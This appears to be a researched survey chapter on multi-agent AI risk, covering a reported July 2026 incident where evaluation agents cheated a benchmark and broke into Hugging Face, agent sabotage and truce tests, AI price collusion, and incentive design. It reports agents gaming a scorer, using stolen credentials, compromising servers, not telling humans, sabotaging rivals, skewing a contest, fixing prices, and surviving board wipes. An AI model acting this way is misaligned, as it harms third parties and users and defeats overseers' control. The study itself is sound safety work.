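In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which many agents begin to misbehave at about the same time. Agents that behave well in most situations may all behave badly in a particular one, and encounter it at about the same time. The cause could be an idea that spreads between agents, or something in a shared environment, such as the code repository that thousands of agents at an AI company work on. A sudden turn can happen without the hidden goal in the older worry, which is about an AI that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere and waits for its chance.

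If Anderson is right, evidence that today's models have no lasting hidden goals is not enough to show that they are safe. Anderson thinks that AI companies underestimate the risk from temporary goals, and that these goals could threaten human survival if large groups of agents pursue them strongly enough.

Anderson also cautions that shared failures are less dangerous than deliberate plotting, and that it isn't clear how strongly agents influence one another in practice. In the July 2026 break-in, some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, but they had probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The experiments on spread are also mixed, since the mind viruses that spread best were ones researchers had bred to spread, and a short warning stopped them.

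Anderson's most practical advice is to have a different model watch the agents, ideally from another family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. Companies usually use a different model, but seldom one from another family. The correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between families suggests that even a monitor from another family would miss some of the same things the agents miss.

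## The July 2026 incident: evaluation agents that acted as a group

In most experiments on how ideas spread between agents, researchers planted the idea themselves. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

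In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from these messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI.

### From a request for help to an attack

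The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

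Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was one of these and left a request for ideas on an internal service that all the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

Within hours, the group could produce the flag for any task without doing the task. The agents could have passed by submitting these flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents discovered a general way to do this.

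On 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and far more of its budget left. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and this successor became the group's main organiser. The next day, another agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them for the whole group. The agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked from records stored at Hugging Face.

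Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a way to extract private data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. By the afternoon they were running commands on the company's servers, and about 60% of the group's messages and files concerned the attack. OpenAI later counted 41 affected servers and four stolen private code repositories.

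At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

### Coordinators and rules

PHASEONE10841's successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that started with the successor. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, as coordination of the attack moved to whichever agents had made the latest breakthrough, including the one that had first run commands on a Hugging Face server.

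By early on 12 July, all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped running, and activity dropped sharply. But many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the drop doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators.

The agents developed rules for sharing work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to call off an activity, and VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" was responsible for a particular file or project. In one team, only the owner could change a certain shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long another agent had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

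The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD.

Some conventions spread by copying. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, made one because the main message list had become too long, and other agents copied that version. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents published keys, and together they signed 429 messages. At least one agent followed a signed message without checking the signature.

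A veto could also enforce an ethical limit. One agent found that it could send email from a compromised account and asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so its objection to deceiving a person didn't extend to breaking into a company.

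### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were impossible for an agent working alone. An agent submits its answer once and then stops running, so only other agents that are still running can learn from how the scorer handles that answer. The successor therefore appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks.

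Recruiters sometimes pressed agents that hesitated. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its chain of thought, the first agent noted a "gut" feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to keep its promise. In an earlier test, an agent volunteered to try something that could crash it permanently. Its transcript ends immediately afterwards. The others waited, grew worried, and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

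The agents that made these sacrifices often had less to lose than it seems. Agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. One such agent had a very large budget left but reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", which made the sacrifice rational. The agent that had invented one type of experiment removed it from its own run minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

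Even so, the agents cooperated more than narrow self-interest would predict. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. This cooperation was collusion, as Hammond and colleagues use the term, because it harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Why they joined

Agents most often joined the group after getting stuck on a task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI tested had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Time may explain part of the gap, since an agent that solves its task can finish, while a stuck agent keeps exploring. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they were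 allowed to reason.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
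| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. If they are accurate, most agents joined because they expected to find something useful for cheating, and about a fifth also wanted to help others. No label covers imitation, but some transcripts show it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

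Many agents recognised that nobody had authorised the attack, but this rarely changed what they did. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials.

A search through all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the incident, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a person, though they didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one agent that had found an exposed private key and posted a call to contain the problem. These agents treated the group as the authority they should report to, although the group was causing the problem.

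### How much the group changed

To measure the group's influence, researchers would need to give the same model the same impossible tasks without a message board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test or question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it off even to its own researchers.

Agents can do some of this without a group, as two incidents earlier in the year show. In May, an agent in training couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task and tried on its own to reach the internet. A few days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file. Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started used the July message board, and they were unrepresentative because, as Anderson notes, the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure is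 therefore weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond if others invited it to join an attack.

The evidence that the group made its members more capable is stronger than the evidence that it made them more willing to do harm. Agents built on one another's discoveries within hours, and Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's server, but agents may have joined either because their peers were taking part or because the attack now looked likely to succeed.

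To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also removed several safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and the instructions that its commercial products give their models. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. But a large group needs only a few agents to start acting together, and a single request for help was enough to start the July message board. If one agent in ten would try to compromise infrastructure without safeguards and one in a thousand with them, about 20 out of 20,000 agents would still try.

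AI agents did most of the investigation's analysis because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The accounts of teamwork are therefore less certain than the existence of the messages.

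In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport thinks the word "swarm" makes such events sound more frightening than they are and calls the real explanation "relatively mundane". The explanation is mundane in one respect, since the record can be explained by language models reading and answering one another's notes. But exchanging notes was enough for the models to coordinate a break-in at a real company.

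A smaller case involved a model from a different company, Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. In the most serious sequence, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, the case is better evidence that agents will accept a stranger's offer than that being in a group changes their behaviour. In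 some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

### Whether such groups grow more ambitious

The July group's goal was to pass a test. Anderson argues that later groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their member agents, because of how such groups form, drift and survive. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen about how groups of agents could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

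An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to form a group, because it needs more computing power, access and help. Agents with modest goals can usually reach them alone. Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck. As agents become more capable, the ones that still get stuck will probably be those with the most ambitious goals.

But an agent can also get stuck on a small goal. In May, agents left notes for one another because they couldn't find a protein database file. A better model would have had the same problem, since the file was inaccessible. As long as developers give agents broken tasks by accident, some groups will form around trivial goals. The formation argument is more convincing for agents whose tasks all have solutions.

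Drift happens within the group. If members occasionally pick up new goals, those with ambitious goals have the most reason to seek influence, so their goals should spread furthest. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar danger that would need to occur only once, in which a single copy of a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal by chance and passes it to other copies through shared memory or text.

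Anderson concedes that the July group's goal didn't drift in this way. Its methods became more ambitious, from asking for a hint to breaking into a company, and many members came to value credentials and access as generally useful, but these seem to have remained means to the original goal. The successor hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When it sent agents to check and they found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the break-in, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Six days is also a short time to look for drift.

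Cotra, one of the investigators, is more worried about what agents could do next. In remarks quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Cotra says another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of setting one up within six months.

If developers or accidents keep shutting groups down, selection should leave those with the most persistent goals and the best ability to hide. Anderson points out that OpenAI wiped an earlier message board without detecting it, and that agents later built a new one. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which staff had noticed the board in late June but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't recognise its importance. An essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes three such groups in three months,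 each arising from the remains of the one before.

This sequence shows that a wipe may not end the problem, but it doesn't show selection for ambition. Wiping the board on 6 July erased every message, whatever the agents that wrote them wanted. Two days later, new runs of a model that had trained while the earlier board existed built another one, so the habit most likely survived through training. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left by the earlier group and used them to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. The later agents inherited tools rather than a goal, and a group with a more dangerous goal could have used those tools just as well.

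## Collusion and conflict between agents with their own goals

The agents in the July 2026 incident had similar tasks and little reason to fight one another. Agents have more reason to fight when they work for rival sellers or for users who want incompatible things, though rival sellers may earn more by colluding.

### How a price can stay high without an agreement

Suppose n sellers offer the same product, each has the same cost per unit, and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Sellers that tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. If the sellers meet only once, a rival can gain by undercutting any price above cost, so they end up charging roughly that cost.

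If they meet every round and can see one another's prices, a high price can last. Say that it earns the sellers a total profit of π per round. Each seller charges it as long as everyone else has done so, but after a single undercut they all price at cost for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. A seller that keeps to the high price earns π/n in every round, which is worth

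π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes almost all of π once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is therefore at least as good when 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derived this condition for the European Commission in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003). To sustain collusion, two sellers need a δ of at least 1/2, three need 2/3 and eight need 7/8. Collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more to take from the others. A seller that cheats triples its profit for one round if there are three sellers, and earns eight times as much if there are eight.

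The threat to price at cost is believable because a seller whose rivals all charge cost can't do better by charging any other price, and the sellers don't have to discuss any of this.

Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, argued that this model predicts far too much collusion. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the daily δ is about 0.9999. The model then implies that more than 7,000 sellers who checked prices daily could keep a monopoly price, which doesn't happen. Ellison's main explanation is that sellers often can't see their rivals' discounts. A seller that gets no orders this month doesn't know whether customers needed nothing or a rival secretly offered them 10% off. To deter cheating, sellers then have to start a temporary price war whenever sales are suspiciously low, even if nobody cheated. This obstacle is smallest in online shops, where software can read every listed price within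 minutes.

### What simple learning programs do

The condition shows that patient sellers could keep prices high, but learning agents might not discover how. The best-known evidence that they can is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). The researchers had two programs compete using Q-learning, an old and simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept an estimate of long-run profit for every price in every situation, 3,375 estimates in all.

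After each round, the program adjusted one of these estimates towards the profit it had just made plus the discounted value of the situation that followed. At first it chose prices at random, then it increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. It had no prior information about the market and couldn't communicate with its rival.

The two pricing programs earned 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over normal competition. Three programs earned 64%, and four earned 56%. Programs that had no memory, or that gave no weight to future profit, priced close to the competitive level, as theory predicts.

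To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices and the same drop and recovery after a forced cut. But prices also dropped and recovered when they forced one program to raise its price, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. In about nine out of ten pairs, the programs returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

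The researchers then paired each program with a script that charged a high price until it was undercut, then punished the other program permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut the script and lost the high profits. The researchers also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's usual partner, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own behaviour. The partner's response therefore deters a one-round cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover which cuts would be profitable.

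Calvano and colleagues found that agents gained almost nothing by deviating, but they seem to have checked single moves rather than whole plans. Training length also matters. In five pairs that trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the best plan gained 10.4%.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and stopped them learning, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. This suggests that the programs had not learned a general strategy of punishing cheats, which they could have used in a new market. Breaking up the pairs lowered prices, but the effect may not last if the programs can still learn. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched programs that kept learning recovered much of their extra profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

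The original training was slow, taking about 850,000 rounds in one typical setting, or nearly a century if prices change once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced algorithms that learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs. It is also unclear how many companies use such programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software.

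### Language models need no practice

The objection about speed doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being software.

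The agents soon charged well above the competitive price, but how far above depended on small differences in the wording of their instructions. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

The agents sometimes mentioned price wars in their notes, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Reasoning about avoiding a price war is therefore one cause of the high prices, but the effect is small, so there may be others.

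Under the repeated-game model, less patient sellers should find it harder to collude, but telling the agents that early profit is better than late profit left their average price almost unchanged, at 1.69. They may have been following a general idea that price wars are bad for business rather than weighing present against future profit.

GPT-4 is now old, so Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. A shopkeeper can't rule out collusion by asking the model about it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into a cartel, it said it wouldn't.

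In Anthropic's pricing test, published in August 2026, between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In games where they could talk privately, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would sell what. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

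The price floors are clearly collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret. Sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when competition is fierce, because anyone who charges more sells nothing. Collusion would keep the price further above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report that margin or how many games it ran. In theory, even eight sellers can collude without talking if each values the next round's profit at least 7/8 as much as this round's, and an agent that cares about its total profit over many rounds easily meets that threshold.

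### From the laboratory to real markets

Most of these experiments used identical agents, while real sellers differ in their software, data and goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which of these differences affect collusion. Their agents ran mainly on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to consider only immediate profit.

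| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, so having one very capable agent in a market doesn't necessarily make it more competitive.

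The simple condition doesn't explain how the number of sellers affected prices. Five sellers need a δ of only 0.8, which patient agents should meet, but they never settled on a high price. The condition covers only whether sellers would keep to a high price once they reach it, and five agents may find it hard to reach one without talking. A private channel removes that difficulty, which makes the price floors in Anthropic's test more worrying than the matching prices.

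High prices can also attract new competitors. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random, the extra profit fell from 85% to less than 60% of what a monopoly would gain. That is still a lot, but the entrant was another learning program that could join in the collusion. A new seller trying to win customers quickly might bring prices down further.

Evidence from real markets is scarce. The most relevant comes from Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, cited by Keppo and colleagues. Pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the laboratory finding that collusion requires similar sellers, and it suggests that the risk will grow if most shops in a market rely on the same few models. But the study doesn't show whether the software had learned to collude, since badly trained software may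 also charge too much.

The law treats the two versions of Anthropic's test differently. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices that sellers reach without communicating are generally lawful, and the American court cases about pricing algorithms so far have concerned agreements. A prosecutor could therefore point to the agreed price floors, but would have a much weaker case against agents that only watched a listings board, even if customers paid the same in both versions. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", so companies probably can't escape blame for an agreement by saying that their software made it.

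### Three agents and one program

Agents with different goals may also fail to cooperate when cooperation would be better for all of them. Anthropic tested this after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers) to convert the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, from Python to another language. Anthropic gave each agent a different target language and didn't tell it about the other agents. It watched them for four hours in each episode, and ran 120 episodes with each model.

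Each agent was trying to replace the whole program with its own version, so at most one could succeed. Every model Anthropic tested soon treated the others' interference as deliberate. The agents sabotaged one another's work, defended their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and each was following an instruction as legitimate as its rivals'.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some ended in passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, which required all three to agree on a way to stop. The rest were still unsettled when time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

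A truce can be worth more to users than a fight. Suppose that getting the preferred language is worth 9 to each agent's user, that each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning, and that each user loses 4 to damage and delay in a long fight. On average, fighting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to each user. Drawing lots gives the same chance of winning without the damage and delay, so it is worth 3. All three users would prefer to draw lots, so the fight is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

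To stop fighting, an agent has to realise that its rivals have different instructions rather than bad intentions, and have some reason to believe that they will stop too. Anthropic attributes the poor results of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents wanted. In many episodes that ended well, the agents left messages apologising, removed their harmful code, explained the contradiction and asked a person to intervene.

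The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it counts only how episodes ended. Both Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before making peace. In some runs, the winner ended the conflict by force and later restored the others' access. One Mythos Preview agent weighed the harm that removing its rivals' access could do to real colleagues against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

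Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't always more restrained. A more capable model may be better at negotiating a truce, but it can also use force sooner and more effectively. Outside a test, even a short lockout could stop a company from serving its customers.

The test covers only one kind of dispute, between copies of the same model with wide powers over a shared machine. Copies may understand one another more easily than agents from different companies would. Ordinary access controls could have prevented much of the sabotage by letting only one agent change the program. The agents' instructions would still have contradicted each other, though, and only the people who gave those instructions could properly resolve that.

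### Who pays for cooperation

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a contest over which language made the program run best. The agent that wanted Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

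The contest ended the sabotage, but it also took a decision away from people. Two users lost what they had asked for under an agreement they knew nothing about, and the winning agent had skewed the rules in its own favor. A truce in which all three agents stop and ask a person what to do avoids the same damage and leaves the choice to the users.

To agree on the contest, the agents had to work out what the others wanted, offer terms that each preferred to fighting, and keep their word after losing. Sellers need the same skills to maintain a cartel. For them, the equivalent of sabotage is a price war, which hurts sellers but helps customers. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly broke truces in the Vending-Bench Arena simulation, which probably made drinks cheaper for the simulated customers.

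Training a model to avoid conflict with other agents could make it better at fixing prices, and training it to compete harder could make it worse at ending a pointless fight. Developers can't tell which kind of cooperation they are rewarding just by looking at how well the agents get along. Three agents that stop damaging a shared program help their users without harming anyone else, whereas three sellers that stop undercutting one another make their customers pay more, and the customers have no agent in the conversation to object.

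## Changing the payoffs: incentives, taxes and contracts

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, each agent defects because defection earns it more, whatever the other does. The most direct remedy is to make defection earn less. Suppose each defector must pay t to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
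| **A defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperating is better for A when t is above 2. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when t is above 1. Any t above 2 therefore makes cooperation best for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cooperate and get 3 each, so neither has to pay t.

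A payment of t = 1.5 is too small to sustain mutual cooperation. An agent whose partner cooperates still does better by defecting and paying (3.5 against 3), while an agent whose partner defects does better by cooperating and collecting the payment (1.5 against 1). In each pure equilibrium, one agent defects and pays the other, which cooperates, and the two get 5 in total instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

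All this takes for granted that somebody knows the payoffs, can see who defected and can make the defector pay.

### A planner that learns what to pay

If nobody knows the right payments in advance, a program might learn them. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planner to a game between two learning agents. After each round, the planner could give each agent up to 3 points or take up to 3 away. Its aim was to raise the sum of the agents' original payoffs.

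Ordinary reinforcement learning suits this job badly because a payment doesn't change the players' total payoff in the round in which the planner makes it. The payment changes what the players learn, which affects the total only through their later choices. So the planner calculated how a payment would shift each player's chance of cooperating at the next learning update and how that shift would affect the total. It then adjusted its payments in the direction that raised the predicted total.

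The players initially cooperated a quarter of the time in a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above. After 4,000 rounds, the chance that both cooperated was 98.7% with the planner and 0.004% without it. The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing defection required less spending because defection was rare, and the planner's payments shrank towards zero.

Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and ran the games for another 4,000 rounds. Mutual cooperation fell to 0.48% in the prisoner's dilemma but stayed at 99.6% in another game, the stag hunt. A stag hunt player does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and defects only for fear that the partner won't. The two countries in the off-switch example face a stag hunt, so a temporary payment might be enough to move their systems from acting to waiting. Agents in a real prisoner's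 dilemma would need a permanent incentive.

These players were very simple learners, with one adjustable number each, and in the main experiments the planner could calculate exactly how they would learn. When it had to estimate the payoffs from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the planner handed out more than four times as much per round. Companies are unlikely to tell an outside planner in detail how their agents learn, so the result with estimated payoffs is probably the more relevant one. The method can also be used for any aim, so a planner meant to maximise sellers' profits could use the same calculation to teach them to keep prices high.

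### Agents that pay one another

A group without a planner can still use payments if its members pay each other. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent earns a reward of 10 by leaving through a door. The door opens only while the other agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1. Neither has an incentive to pull the lever unless the other pays for it. If the agent at the door offers slightly more than 1, both gain.

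Simply giving agents a "pay" button didn't work reliably. The recipient needs many rounds to learn that pulling the lever brings a payment, so the payer sees a cost now and no benefit until much later. Yang and colleagues therefore separated two kinds of learning. At the lower level, each agent plays a round and updates its policy to earn more, counting both the game's rewards and any payments from others. At the upper level, each payer plays another round against the updated agents and asks whether its payments helped. If η stands for the settings that determine its payments, θ for the recipient's updated policy and J for the payer's own earnings in the game, the payer follows the slope

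dJ/dη = (dθ/dη) × (dJ/dθ),

less the cost of the payments. The first factor is how much a change in payments changes the recipient, and the second is how much that change in the recipient benefits the payer. This is one way for an agent to influence what others learn, and agents can also do it through their ordinary moves.

Pairs of these agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three, where two were needed at the lever, came close to 8. Ordinary learners had negative totals. In a harder game, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their combined harvest approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise the total.

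However, each agent still maximises its own reward, so an agent that can reward others can induce behaviour that benefits only itself. In one test, Yang and colleagues paired an ordinary learner with an agent that could give it rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This agent taught the learner to cooperate and then defected against it. Their total was near −3, whereas mutual cooperation would have given −2. The learner had no way to refuse the rewards.

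The apple-picker's payments also became less accurate over time. Early in training, it paid scripted test partners much more for cleaning successfully than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing, so the difference no longer affected the apple-picker's harvest. A partner that kept exploring might have learned that it could be paid for pretending to clean. An incentive that works well can therefore go unchecked even after it stops rewarding the right thing.

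### Taxes that learn

A tax applies the same schedule to every agent, so nobody has to judge which agents deserve a payment or which are being selfish, and the tax office needs to observe only what it taxes. For instance, when Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million requests for 117 places, a fee of one cent per request would have cost them $24,000, or about $205 for each accepted job. Agents with less valuable jobs would have had good reason to ask less often. But someone has to set the fee, and one that is too high would keep out useful work.

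Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a program to set such rates in *The AI Economist* (2021). Their simulated agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money, and some were much better builders than others. The program, called the planner, chose the income tax rates for each of ten simulated years and returned the revenue to everyone in equal shares. As in Baumann's work, the planner and the agents learned together, which is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. To make learning more stable, Zheng and colleagues first exposed the agents to random tax rates, so that the agents knew how to respond to taxes before the planner began learning in earnest.

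They compared the planner's taxes with those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, tuned to perform as well as possible in the simulation. In the simplest economy, where each agent only chose how much to work, the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula. In the four-agent economy with trade, it beat the formula by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity and by 8% on a measure that gives extra weight to the poor. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

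The formula did worse because it ignores how agents affect one another. When the planner raised a tax rate that only the best builder earned enough to pay, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest agents, who sold them, lost income. The agents also found ways to avoid tax. High earners moved income between years to stay in the lower brackets, so they paid less than if they had earned the same total evenly. The planner still beat the formula. But its rates were highest for middle incomes, and Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation for the schedules it chose. People may be reluctant to live under a tax that nobody can explain, even if it performs well.

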